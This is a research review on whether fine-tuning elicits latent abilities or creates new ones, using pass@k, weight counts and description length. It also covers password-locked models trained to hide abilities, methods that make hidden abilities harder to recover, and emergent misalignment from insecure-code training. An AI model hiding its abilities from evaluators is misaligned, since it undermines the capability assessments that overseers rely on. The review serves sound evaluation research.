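When a model fails a test before fine-tuning and passes it afterwards, fine-tuning may have taught it a new ability or brought out one it already had. Researchers call the first *teaching*, or capability creation, and the second *elicitation*. The difference matters for safety. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that people with little data and computing power may be able to bring out a latent ability, while teaching a new one takes more information.

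### Why a gain in accuracy can't decide

Suppose two models both score 0% on a multiplication test. The first can multiply but writes its answers in words, which the marking program rejects, while the second never learned to multiply. After fine-tuning, both score 90%. Fine-tuning elicited an existing ability in the first model and taught the second a new one, but the test scores are identical in both cases.

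*Target-Independent Micro-Interventions for Predicting Training Response Across Language-Model Families* (2026) turns this into a theorem. Take two models with the same measured capability, and let $r$ and $r'$ be how much each improves under the same small dose of training. Anyone who predicts the improvement from capability alone must make the same prediction for both, so the larger of the two errors, $e$ and $e'$, satisfies

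$$\max\{e,e'\}\ge\tfrac12\lVert r-r'\rVert.$$

If two models have the same test score before fine-tuning, but one then gains 40 points and the other gains 10, the best single prediction from that score is a gain of 25, which is wrong by 15 points for both. The score doesn't measure how a model responds to training. The paper's remedy is to measure that response directly, with small controlled training interventions.

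A higher score shows that training changed what a model tends to do, but Li and Liu argue that a claim about what it *can* do needs other evidence. Researchers have looked for such evidence in how often the base model succeeds when it gets many attempts, how few weights have to change, and how much information the model takes from the training data.

### What the base model can reach

Li and Liu define a model's *accessible support* as the set of behaviours it can produce within a finite budget. The budget limits sampling, search and optimization, and how far training may move the model from its starting point. They call fine-tuning elicitation if it makes behaviours in this set more reliable, and creation if it enlarges the set.

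The budget makes a large difference. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

A behaviour with a probability of one in a thousand per attempt has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a thousand attempts. If the probability is one in a million, that chance falls to 0.1%.

Li and Liu distinguish four regimes.

| Regime | The base model before training | What training has to supply |
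|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | Produces the behaviour reliably | Examples or preferences that stabilize it |
| Tail reweighting | Produces it rarely, but often enough to show up in many attempts | A way to pick out the rare successes |
| Barrier-crossing discovery | Would have to complete a chain of unlikely steps | Search, rewards for useful steps, tools or interaction |
| Unsupported | Gives it no probability | New information, stronger pretraining or a different architecture |

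Tail reweighting is the easiest regime to mistake for creation, because it can produce a sudden jump in scores. It also complicates comparisons between training methods. RL may beat supervised fine-tuning only because it has a checker to pick out rare successes. Li and Liu recommend comparing RL with supervised fine-tuning on answers selected by the same kind of checker.

Barriers and tails differ in how the model can get past them. Suppose a proof needs ten steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. A complete attempt succeeds about once in ten billion tries. But if a program can check each step and save the correct ones, the model needs about ten tries per step, or a hundred in all. Li and Liu accept that RL can help create capabilities, but in such cases they credit the whole system, because the reward works only after search or interaction has exposed something worth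 rewarding.

The proof example also shows a weakness of the definition. Training on the proof is elicitation if the budget includes search with a step checker, because the base model could already reach the proof that way, but it is creation if the budget includes only complete attempts. Li and Liu concede that accessible support has no unique estimator and call it a diagnostic concept. It depends on the base model, the way of sampling, the evaluation signal and the compute budget, so two researchers with different budgets can reach opposite conclusions about the same training run without either making a mistake.

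### Repeated sampling after reinforcement learning

The best-known dispute over elicitation is about reinforcement learning (RL) with automatically checked answers. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares base models with their RL-trained versions on the same problems, counting a problem as solved if any of $k$ attempts is correct. The share of problems solved is called pass@k. With $k=1$ it is ordinary accuracy, and with a large $k$ it estimates how many problems a model can solve at all.

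The mathematics tests used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The RL versions did better when $k$ was small, but as $k$ rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Tests of programming and of mathematics with images gave similar results, although most of those comparisons started from models that had already been instruction-tuned.

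An invented example shows how the curves can cross. A base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt. After RL, the model solves 80 of them 90% of the time and never solves the other 20. This raises its single-attempt accuracy from 5% to 72%. But with 128 attempts at each problem, the base model solves nearly all 100, while the trained model solves 80.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern when they measured accuracy on individual problems. On Minerva, RL increased both the number of problems that the 7-billion-parameter model almost always solved and the number that it never solved. In one of their own training runs, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily.

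They conclude that RL made the models better at finding solutions the base models could already reach. As further evidence, they measured how likely the base model was to give the RL model's answers, and found them among its most likely answers. They checked only two competition problems this way, with 16 answers from each model per problem.

The narrowing is harder to explain by ideal reweighting. The tilt formula raises the share of correct answers on every prompt where the base model has any, so if a solvable problem becomes unsolvable, something about actual training must be the cause. For instance, a rare correct answer may never turn up in a group of eight attempts, and updates on other problems may then make it even less likely. Part of the cause is a loss of variety. When Yue and colleagues made the RL model's sampling more random, to match the base model's variety, the model solved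 slightly more problems given many attempts, but still fewer than the base model. Sampling 32 answers per prompt during training instead of 8 also helped only slightly. Adding a small KL penalty, which discourages drift from the base model, left accuracy about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

RL also fell well short of bringing out everything the base model could do. With six RL algorithms, the RL model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. The two scores would have been equal if the RL model had solved on its first attempt every problem the base model could solve in 256.

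By contrast, Yue and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved more problems at every $k$ after supervised training on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. This reverses the common idea that supervised learning teaches imitation and RL leads to discovery. It fits Li and Liu's view that the source of the answers matters more than the loss function.

#### Lucky guesses

With enough attempts, a model can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning. The risk is large on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A set of 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer about 64% of the time.

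Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning on problems that the models solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems and the RL model for 23 of 25. On the 2024 AIME, the base model had a valid solution for five of six problems, with one unclear case excluded, and the RL model for four of six. These checks rule out that the base models were only guessing, but the AIME sample is very small. The programming results are stronger evidence, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

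Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) replied in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* with a stricter measure, which counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. Another language model judges the reasoning. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter RL model stayed ahead of its base model on recent AIME problems as the number of attempts grew. How much hidden ability the base models have therefore depends partly on what counts as a solution.

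#### Longer and better-ordered training

Another reply is that the RL runs were too short or too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer on a wider range of tasks. It outperformed its starting model across many values of $k$, even on some tasks where the starting model failed every attempt. The starting model had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, so the experiment shows gains over that model, but not over one that had only been pretrained.

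The dispute was still open in 2026. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for the opposite conclusion to Yue and colleagues' when training follows a curriculum. To see why the order of problems could matter, suppose a base model solves a hard problem once in a billion attempts, so in practice RL has no successes to reward. If training on easier problems first raises that rate to one in a hundred, RL on the hard problem can begin. Each stage only makes the model do more often what it could already do at that stage, but by the end it can do things that were out of the base model's reach.

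Failures by the base model are also hard to interpret. If it fails all 1,024 attempts at a problem, its true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. To show that RL has created an ability, researchers need problems on which the base model's success rate is far too low for the RL run to have sampled a success. Establishing such a low rate requires a very large number of attempts.

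The results of Yue and colleagues also may not hold for frontier systems. Each of their training steps used 128 prompts with 8 answers each, or 1,024 attempts, so matching the 100 million attempts in Reflection AI's run would take almost 98,000 steps. They leave open whether RL on a larger scale would overtake the base models, and suggest it might if the models interacted with an environment over many turns. Outsiders can rarely repeat the test on a leading model because it requires the base model, which developers seldom release.

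### How few weights have to change

If an ability is already in the network, a very small change to the weights might be enough to bring it out. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Donoway and colleagues, tests this by training a handful of randomly chosen weights and freezing all the others. The result is the share of the performance gap that this limited training recovers,

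$$\frac{A_m-A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{full}}-A_{\text{base}}},$$

where $A_m$ is performance after training $m$ weights, $A_{\text{base}}$ is the base model's performance, and $A_{\text{full}}$ is performance after training all the weights. If a base model scores 20% and full fine-tuning raises this to 80%, a limited version that scores 50% has recovered half the gap.

Training 10 to 100 weights recovered up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. The share recovered rose with the number of trained weights along an S-shaped logistic curve, across several task types and model sizes.

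The researchers chose the weights at random, without looking for places where a change would be especially effective. At 16 bits per weight, 100 weights can hold at most 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes. Most of the ability must therefore come from the frozen weights, as it did in Gan and Isola's random search.

The result doesn't show which ability the training brought out. If half the gap exists because the base model formats answers badly or keeps writing after it has finished, changing a few weights may close that half without affecting its reasoning. The 50% is also the upper end of the results, so less of the gap closed on some tasks.

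A small share of the weights can also hold a substantial amount of information. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Reasoning and Adaptation*, from 2026, reports that setting fewer than 0.05% of a model's weights to zero, and changing nothing else, can match full fine-tuning. In the largest models tested, this was true with RL, supervised fine-tuning and a method in which the model learns from its own answers. With RL, deletion's shortfall relative to full fine-tuning shrank steadily as models grew from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

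Deleting 0.05% of the weights in an 8-billion-weight model means deleting 4 million. Training determines which ones, and specifying them can take tens of millions of bits. That is more than 10,000 times the capacity of 100 trained weights, and enough to store something new. So the deletion result shows that fine-tuning needs to change very little of the network, but it is weaker evidence that the model already had the ability.

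#### Chess puzzles and unfamiliar ciphers

Fine-tuning seems to teach some abilities from scratch. In 2025 work by Donoway and colleagues, cited in Anthropic's essay on persona selection, small pretrained models learned to solve difficult chess puzzles. They appeared to acquire the skill during fine-tuning rather than already have it.

The same essay cites a 2025 finding by Guo and colleagues that language models struggle to learn new encryption schemes that are uncommon in pretraining data. It treats this as some evidence that post-training mostly elicits existing abilities. If fine-tuning can't teach an unfamiliar cipher, its successes with familiar material probably draw on what the model already knows. But the models might also have struggled because they had too few examples or an unsuitable training method, and the chess result shows that small models can sometimes learn a demanding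 skill. Both findings are consistent with the view that fine-tuning can teach new abilities but needs much more data or computation to do so than to elicit existing ones. The essay describes the question as very poorly understood.

Counting changed weights also can't distinguish an old ability from a simple new one. A model might learn from a few examples, by changing few weights, to end every reply with an invented word. The test would count this habit as an old ability, though no one would say it was latent in the base model. A better measure would compare the size of the change with how much the model had to learn.

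### How much the model learns from the data

Excess description length (EDL), which Donoway, Joren and colleagues introduced in 2026, measures how much information a model gains from its training data, in bits. It builds on the link between prediction and compression. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of $p$, an efficient code based on that model needs $-\log_2 p$ bits to transmit the answer. An answer with a probability of 1/16 takes 4 bits, and one with a probability of 0.87 takes about 0.2 bits. This length is the training loss on that answer, measured in bits.

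Now suppose Alice and Bob have identical copies of a base model. Alice has a set of questions with answers, and Bob has only the questions. Alice encodes the first answer using the model's predictions and sends it to Bob. Both then train their copies on it in the same way, and Alice uses the updated model to encode the next answer. By the end, Bob has all the answers and the same trained model as Alice. The total number of bits Alice sent is the sum of the model's losses on each example *before* training on it.

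Some of those bits bought no lasting improvement, because even the final model can't predict every answer perfectly. EDL subtracts them:

$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)-n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*).$$

Here $\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)$ is the loss on example $i$ just before the model trains on it, $n$ is the number of examples, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the final model's average loss on new examples of the same kind.

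If five examples have losses of 4, 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 bits, their total loss is 6 bits. With a final test loss of 0.2 bits per example, five new examples would have a total loss of $5\times0.2=1$ bit, so the EDL is $6-1=5$ bits. The first example contributes 3.8 of those bits.

If the training answers are random, the model may memorize them but can't predict new ones any better. Alice's bits and the final model's bits are then about equal, so the EDL is close to zero. Random answers are a useful control because EDL isn't supposed to count effort or memorization.

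#### The signatures of elicitation and teaching

Suppose a second model starts with the same loss of 4 bits but has to learn the task. After five examples, its losses total 20 bits and its test loss is still 3.5, so its EDL is $20-17.5=2.5$ bits. After 1,000 examples, its losses have averaged 2 bits and its test loss has fallen to 0.2, so its EDL is $2{,}000-200=1{,}800$ bits. The table compares it with the model in the previous example, assuming the earlier model's loss stays at 0.2.

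| Invented model | EDL after 5 examples | Per example | EDL after 1,000 examples | Per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already has the ability | 5 bits | 1 | 5 bits | 0.005 |
| Has to learn it | 2.5 bits | 0.5 | 1,800 bits | 1.8 |

Both models begin with a loss of 4 bits and end at 0.2, but one took 360 times as much information from the data.

Donoway and colleagues propose two signatures based on this kind of difference. In elicitation, total EDL is small compared with the improvement, and EDL per example falls steadily as the data set grows. In teaching, total EDL is large, and EDL per example can rise before it falls, because many skills have several parts and a model may have to see all of them before it can handle new cases. If a task has ten equally common parts and each example shows one at random, seeing all ten takes about 29 examples on average. Until then, further examples can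 become more valuable.

One example may be enough for elicitation because it can identify which of many tasks the model should do. The example doesn't need to teach the task, since the model can already do it. If a model can do 1,024 tasks and assigns them equal probability, identifying the right one removes 10 bits of uncertainty. The conditioning account explains the broad effects of small data sets in a similar way.

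*Bits That Count*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, tested the signatures on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. When a model already had an ability, a few bits from a single example were often enough to bring out a large part of its maximum performance. Teaching a model an ability it lacked took orders of magnitude more information to reach comparable performance.

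The most convincing test changes what a model knows before it is fine-tuned on a task. Donoway and colleagues report that when models were first taught to multiply, fine-tuning on a later task went from teaching an ability to eliciting one, and the relevant information thresholds fell by a factor of 10 to 100. The later task was the same, so its difficulty can't explain the change. The experiments used Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and a model trained on simple stories.

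EDL also helps predict when a low-rank update will do worse than training all the weights. In elicitation, Donoway and colleagues found that performance suffered once EDL exceeded about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained weight. In teaching, this happened at 1 bit or more. For an update with 65,000 trained weights, that is roughly 650 to 6,500 bits for elicitation and at least 65,000 bits for teaching. They don't yet have a theory that explains these thresholds.

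#### When format looks like ability

Early training can be misleading because models learn the format of the answers quickly. Suppose every training answer begins with "The answer is", and before training the model's loss is 20 bits on those words and 4 bits on the answer itself. After a few examples, the loss on the opening words is almost zero. EDL per example therefore starts high and then drops, which is the pattern characteristic of elicitation, even if the model has hardly begun to learn the task. EDL per example rises only later, as the model learns to give correct answers.

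Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the tokens that contain the answer. This works for arithmetic, but it is harder to apply when the training data contains long reasoning, because a phrase such as "let me check this" might be either style or part of the method.

#### What EDL can miss

EDL is an average over the test data, so it gives little weight to rare skills. If a model learns a rule that saves 1 bit on 1% of the questions, the average saving is 0.01 bits per question. A model could learn something important, such as how to carry out one dangerous procedure, and still have a low EDL on a broad test. To detect this, researchers would need a test set that concentrates on that skill.

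EDL also depends on the training algorithm. With a very low learning rate, an ability the model already has would emerge slowly, keeping losses high for many examples, so the model's EDL could resemble that of a model learning from scratch. Comparisons between models are meaningful only with the same training method, and even then a setting that works well for one model may work badly for another.

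The framework covers only supervised fine-tuning. It doesn't yet apply to RL, where Alice has no fixed answers to send, so it can't settle the dispute over pass@k.

### Testing the criteria on a hidden ability

To test these measures, researchers need models whose abilities they already know. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues built such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) by fine-tuning a strong model to perform well only when the prompt contains a password. Without the password, the model imitates a much weaker one. In one case, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters learned to write code like Pythia-1B, a small older model. Researchers know the model still has the hidden ability because it performs well when given the password.

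Greenblatt and colleagues then tried to recover the ability without the password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often restored most of it. RL often worked too, even though it supplied only scores.

Password-locked models show that repeated sampling with one kind of prompt can't establish that a network lacks an ability, however many attempts it covers. If the lock works well, the model without the password will solve about as many problems in 1,000 attempts as the weak model it imitates. The stronger ability then seems to be missing, and fine-tuning that restores it seems to create it. Adding the password to the prompt shows that the model already had the ability.

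The other two measures should do better here, but they have a limitation of their own. The table gives the results we expect from each measure in four cases.

| What the model has before training | Many attempts with an ordinary prompt | Weights that must change | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ability it shows rarely | Some successes | Few | Small |
| An ability behind a password | Almost no successes | Few | Small |
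| No ability, and a complex task | Almost no successes | Many | Large |
| No ability, but a simple task | Almost no successes | Few | Small |

Repeated sampling can't distinguish a locked ability from a missing one. The number of weights and the EDL can if the task is complex, but they can't distinguish a locked ability from a simple new habit. Researchers could do that with a control, by giving the same demonstrations to a model that never had the ability, such as a copy whose pretraining data left it out. If the locked model improves after ten demonstrations and the control needs 10,000, the demonstrations alone can't have taught the locked model the task. Donoway and colleagues applied the same idea in reverse when they taught multiplication first, adding the ability instead of hiding it.

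Which methods recover a hidden ability also depends on how it was hidden. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) used a training method based on circuit-breaking to make hidden abilities harder to recover. On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the abilities of both these models and ordinary password-locked ones, but steering did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered what the circuit-broken models could do. Testing with steering alone, or with prompting alone on the programming task, would have missed abilities the models had. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend using fine-tuning, where possible, to find out what a model can do.

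Results from locked models may still not carry over to abilities that a base model picked up in pretraining and never learned to use. Fine-tuning creates a password lock, and if the lock resembles the thin wrappers that Jain and colleagues found, a little more training may remove it. An ability from pretraining might instead be spread over several circuits that have never worked together, and bringing it out might require new connections. To calibrate a measure for that case, researchers could pretrain small models on the separate parts of a skill, vary how often the parts appear together, and record how many weights and bits it takes to combine them.

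## What a claim about fine-tuning must state before it can fail

Emergent misalignment is among the best-known evidence for the persona selection model, but Marks and colleagues wrote their explanation after other researchers had found the effect. In the online discussion of their essay, a critic objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result equally well. If training on insecure code had left models harmless in conversation, defenders could have said that most people who write insecure code are poorly trained and mean well, so the model had correctly inferred that the programmer was unskilled rather than malicious. The critic asked for surprising predictions made before anyone knows the result.

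Marks replied that the right comparison is with the model before fine-tuning. If malicious people write insecure code more often than others do, training on it should raise the rate of malicious behaviour above its starting point, even if they are rare among those who write it. Marks also pointed out that in the training data the model filled in only a few lines of an unfinished program, and those lines always contained a vulnerability. By one estimate in the exchange, about a sixth of the examples gave every user full permissions on a file, although nobody had asked for that.

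### How far the comparison with the untuned model goes

An invented example shows what each side gets right. A base model attributes code to a careful programmer with probability 98.9%, to an incompetent one with probability 1% and to a malicious one with probability 0.1%. The careful programmer leaves a vulnerability in 1% of programs, and the other two each leave one in 50%. As insecure examples accumulate, the probability of the careful programmer approaches zero, but the incompetent programmer remains ten times as likely as the malicious one. The probability of malice therefore levels off at about 9%. That is a large rise from 0.1%, as Marks argued, and it doesn't require most people who write insecure code to be malicious.

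If the incompetent programmer instead leaves a vulnerability 60% of the time, the probability of malice rises to about 6% after two examples and then falls, because each further example slightly favours incompetence. After 25 examples it is back at its starting value of 0.1%, and further examples push it lower. So whether the theory predicts more malice or less depends on whether the rate is 50% or 60%, and nobody has measured that rate in a real model. The critic is right that the theory allowed both results. The details of the training data do support Marks somewhat, since incompetent programmers don't usually make a dangerous mistake every time, but that is a judgment about the data, not a measurement of what the model had learned.

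*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same insecure-code fine-tuning to checkpoints from different points in pretraining. Some became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the sign of the change flipped repeatedly from checkpoint to checkpoint. The researchers conjecture that the representations behind this kind of generalization can suddenly break or recover during pretraining. A defender of the persona account could answer that each checkpoint had learned different associations. That answer would be testable only if someone first measured the associations at each checkpoint and then used them to predict which checkpoints would become safer.

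Marks has a stronger case with the model that answered as if it lived in the nineteenth century after fine-tuning on archaic bird names. Someone who uses such names is surely more likely than average to be writing in that period. The critic agreed that the reverse is harder to argue here. It would require a modern subculture of people who enjoy old bird names, large enough to outweigh all the nineteenth-century text in the corpus, and the critic admitted that this was a stretch without a concrete example.

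Still, a null result would not have forced anyone to give up the theory, because defenders could have said that the model had inferred a modern assistant with antiquarian tastes. The theory has already survived something close to a null result, when Berczi and colleagues found that bird names in a prompt didn't change a model's persona. The theory predicted the direction of the effect, but nobody had stated how small an effect would count as failure.

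### Trusting a theory before knowing its mechanism

Some defenders of the persona picture argue that it deserves more trust than any account of how a network implements it. They use AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, as an analogy. We can be sure that AlphaGo plays well even if every published explanation of how it chooses its moves is wrong.

This is a fair reply to anyone who rejects the persona account merely because its circuits are unknown. But we can check that AlphaGo plays well from its games alone, while the claim that fine-tuning updates a distribution over personas is about a hidden variable. It is more like the claim that AlphaGo estimates its chance of winning from each position, which a record of wins can't establish. We can come to trust the persona account without knowing the mechanism, but only if it makes successful predictions that differ from those of other accounts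 of the hidden variable. The further claim that the network *computes* with a persona variable is about activations and has to be tested there.

### Swapping a variable in a theory and in a network

Such a test usually relies on causal abstraction, a framework for checking whether a short, readable algorithm correctly describes the steps inside a network as well as its answers. A researcher must supply an algorithm with named variables and an alignment map that specifies where each variable is in the activations. The researcher then changes a variable in the algorithm, makes the matching change in the network, and checks whether the outputs agree.

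Suppose an algorithm has one inner variable, $c$, which records the period in which the speaker lives. The algorithm sets $c$ to "modern" or "nineteenth century" based on the prompt, then answers the question as someone from that period would. Let $h(x)$ be the network's activation at some layer on prompt $x$. The alignment map $\phi$ is an invertible function that rewrites $h$ as a new list of numbers. One block of the list, $\phi_c(h)$, is supposed to hold the period, and the rest, $\phi_r(h)$, holds everything else.

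An *interchange intervention* uses two prompts. Let $x$ be a modern question about how many states the United States has, and let $x'$ be an extract from a letter of 1880. The researcher runs the network on both, takes the period block from $x'$, and puts it into the activation for $x$:

$$h^*=\phi^{-1}\big(\phi_c(h(x')),\;\phi_r(h(x))\big).$$

The network then finishes its computation from $h^*$. In the algorithm, the same swap sets $c$ to "nineteenth century" and leaves the question unchanged, so the predicted answer is 38. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network gives the predicted answer.

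Ordinary activation patching is the case in which $\phi$ leaves the activations unchanged. Many concepts don't correspond to single neurons, so researchers often learn $\phi$ instead. In distributed alignment search, a method from Geiger and colleagues, gradient descent adjusts $\phi$ until the swaps succeed as often as possible. This helps researchers find a variable, but it also trains the test to support the theory.

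### When too many explanations pass

Passing a strict causal test doesn't guarantee that an explanation is the only one, even without a learned map. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

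They found 85 different circuits in this network that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations of which logic gate each neuron implements. They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching the network for places that matched them. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

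When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

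These are toy networks, and language models might be more constrained because they use the same weights for so many tasks. Méloux and colleagues also point out that uniqueness may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a model. It matters more here because the five accounts of what fine-tuning changed are incompatible. If a tuned model contains many circuits sufficient for a behaviour, finding one of them in the base model doesn't show that training used it. Unlike Méloux and colleagues, researchers who compare two models know exactly which weights changed and can undo those changes a few at a time.

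The problem is worse when the map $\phi$ is learned. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if $\phi$ can be any invertible function, essentially any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that performs the task. The theorem assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are, and that the network has enough suitably ordered parts to match the algorithm's steps. It also assumes that every input produces a distinct activation at every layer, and that for every possible output, each layer has an activation that can produce it.

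The last two assumptions explain why the result holds. If every prompt produces a different activation, an unrestricted map can identify the prompt from its activation, compute the answer the algorithm would give after the swap, and select an activation that makes the network give that answer. The result therefore hardly depends on the network's own computation.

Their experiments went beyond the theorem by testing networks that can't perform the task. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct next word is "Juana". The algorithm had one inner variable, the order in which the names appear. With a flexible map, language models with random weights reached 100% interchange accuracy, so they apparently implemented the algorithm perfectly without having learned anything.

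Two restrictions removed much of the illusion. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear maps, accuracy roughly followed the model's real ability as training progressed. The flexible map failed when the test sentences used names that weren't in the data used to fit it. The linear restriction assumes that models store concepts linearly, though there is evidence that some concepts are stored in other ways. Testing on new names doesn't require that assumption.

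A researcher should therefore fix the kind of map, the layer and the size of the block before looking at any results, use different words for fitting and testing, and run the same search on a network with random weights. When comparing base and tuned models, the researcher can use a stricter procedure: fit the map on the base model, freeze it, and apply it to the tuned model. If fine-tuning only made the nineteenth-century speaker more probable, the frozen block should still hold the period, and swapping it should still change the answers. A map refitted to the tuned model could hide the change being tested for. But a frozen map could also fail for other reasons, such as a slight rotation of the activations, so its failure would refute only the combined claim that the persona and its location both stayed the same.

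### The parts of a testable claim

A high score can't make up for an unstated assumption. *Position* (2026), a paper about causal claims in interpretability, calls for researchers to name the assumptions under which their explanation is the correct one, to test at least one of them, and to state how the conclusion would change if it failed. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), a falsifiable claim of this kind requires a stable causal unit, predictable effects of interventions and clear criteria for success or failure. For fine-tuning, that comes to seven things to write down before the experiment:

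- The level: outputs, latent variables, circuits or weights. Without it, a defender can move the claim to another level when a result goes badly.
- The components. For a circuit, these are its heads or features. For a latent variable, they are its possible values and a way of measuring each.
- A rival account, with its own prediction for the same experiment. Much of the evidence for personas fits shared gradients equally well.
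- The intervention, such as a change to the training data, a swap of activations or a restoration of old weights.
- The predicted size of the effect. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) describes a method for predicting unintended behaviour before training. On one task, it predicted a rate of 23.2% for a tuned Qwen model, and the actual rate was 63.4%. The method passes if the claim was "the rate will rise" and fails if the claim was "the rate will be within ten points of this".
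- A control that should show no effect, for example random layers or harmless training data.
- A threshold for failure.

Researchers most often leave out the threshold. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) explains that if a numerical threshold is fixed beforehand, researchers can't quietly weaken a claim that misses it. Gupta and colleagues set rules of this kind for their attention swaps, and readers know how uncertain the location of the effect is because the paper reports several rules that its results did not meet. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that psychology adopted preregistration, larger samples and corrections for multiple comparisons after many of its findings failed to replicate. Such corrections matter here too, because someone who tests 1,000 useless features at the usual 5% level should expect about 50 to look important.

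### A preregistration for archaic bird names

The bird-name experiment would be worth repeating under these rules. The claim is that training on archaic names makes a nineteenth-century speaker more probable without changing that speaker's habits. The latent variable is the speaker's period. To measure it, researchers write 100 questions that are unrelated to birds but whose answers reveal a date, such as how many states there are. A judge who doesn't know how each model was trained marks whether each answer fits the nineteenth century. The rival theory is that the effects of training spread through gradient similarity, with no inference about a speaker.

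The intervention uses three training sets that contain the same questions about the same birds and differ only in the names used in the answers. One set uses names that fell out of use before 1890, another uses names that remained standard until the 1950s, and the control uses current names. The researchers train ten copies of an open base model on each set, with different random seeds.

Before training, they measure evidential relevance and gradient similarity on the base model, as in the section on conditioning and reweighting. The test behaviour is giving nineteenth-century answers to the dating questions. The values below are invented and expressed relative to the oldest names.

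| Names in the training answers | Evidence in a prompt | Gradient similarity | Nineteenth-century answers if evidence decides | If similarity decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Died out before 1890 | 1 | 1 | 30% | 30% |
| Standard until the 1950s | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2.5% | 14% |
| Current | 0 | 0 | 1% | 1% |

Neither account can predict the 30%, because it depends on the learning rate and the length of training, but it sets the scale for the row below it. Before fine-tuning, the model gives nineteenth-century answers 1% of the time, and a rise to 30% adds 3.75 to the log odds. A quarter of that increase takes the model from 1% to 2.5%, and three quarters takes it to 14%. The dividing line is half the increase in log odds, which here corresponds to 6%.

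The researchers then commit themselves to these rules:

- Every copy must use its list's names in at least 90% of answers to reworded questions about the same birds. Otherwise training hasn't worked, and there is no verdict.
- If the current names raise the rate of nineteenth-century answers above 2%, the training itself is disturbing the model, and there is again no verdict.
- If the oldest names don't raise the rate at least three points above the rate for current names, the claim fails. Nobody may rescue it with a modern antiquarian.
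- If the 1950s names produce more than half the log-odds rise of the oldest names, and the 95% confidence interval lies wholly above half, the claim fails. If the interval lies wholly below half, the rival fails. If it includes half, the experiment hasn't decided between them.

A riskier prediction is that, if the model infers a date, the 1950s names should make it more likely to say there are 48 states, which was true from 1912 to 1959. They should also increase the probability of that answer more than the probability of 38. A general drift toward old-fashioned language gives no reason to expect this.

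The claim could fail even before training begins. If the oldest names provide no measurable evidence when placed in a prompt, even in log odds, strict conditioning can't explain the effect seen in the original experiment.

A claim about mechanism needs its own conditions for failure. Researchers could find a direction for the date in the base model, using dated letters that don't mention birds, and then restore the base model's value along that direction in the tuned copies. The claim that training works through this direction would fail if the restoration removed less than half of the effect, or if doing the same with random directions removed more than a tenth of it. Either result would leave open the claim about the speaker's period, since the network might represent the period somewhere else.

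### Forecasts from the data and the base model

One preregistered experiment can succeed by luck, but luck would be a much less plausible explanation if a theory predicted the results of hundreds of training runs from the data and the model before training.

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of this kind, with over 5,000 questions about 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sycophancy and deception. Each question asks whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will make one kind of misbehaviour more common. An increase counts only if it is statistically significant and larger than the changes that harmless fine-tuning causes in the same model. The second condition closes a gap in Marks's reply, because a comparison with the untuned model alone can't separate the effect of bad data from the effect of fine-tuning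 on any data.

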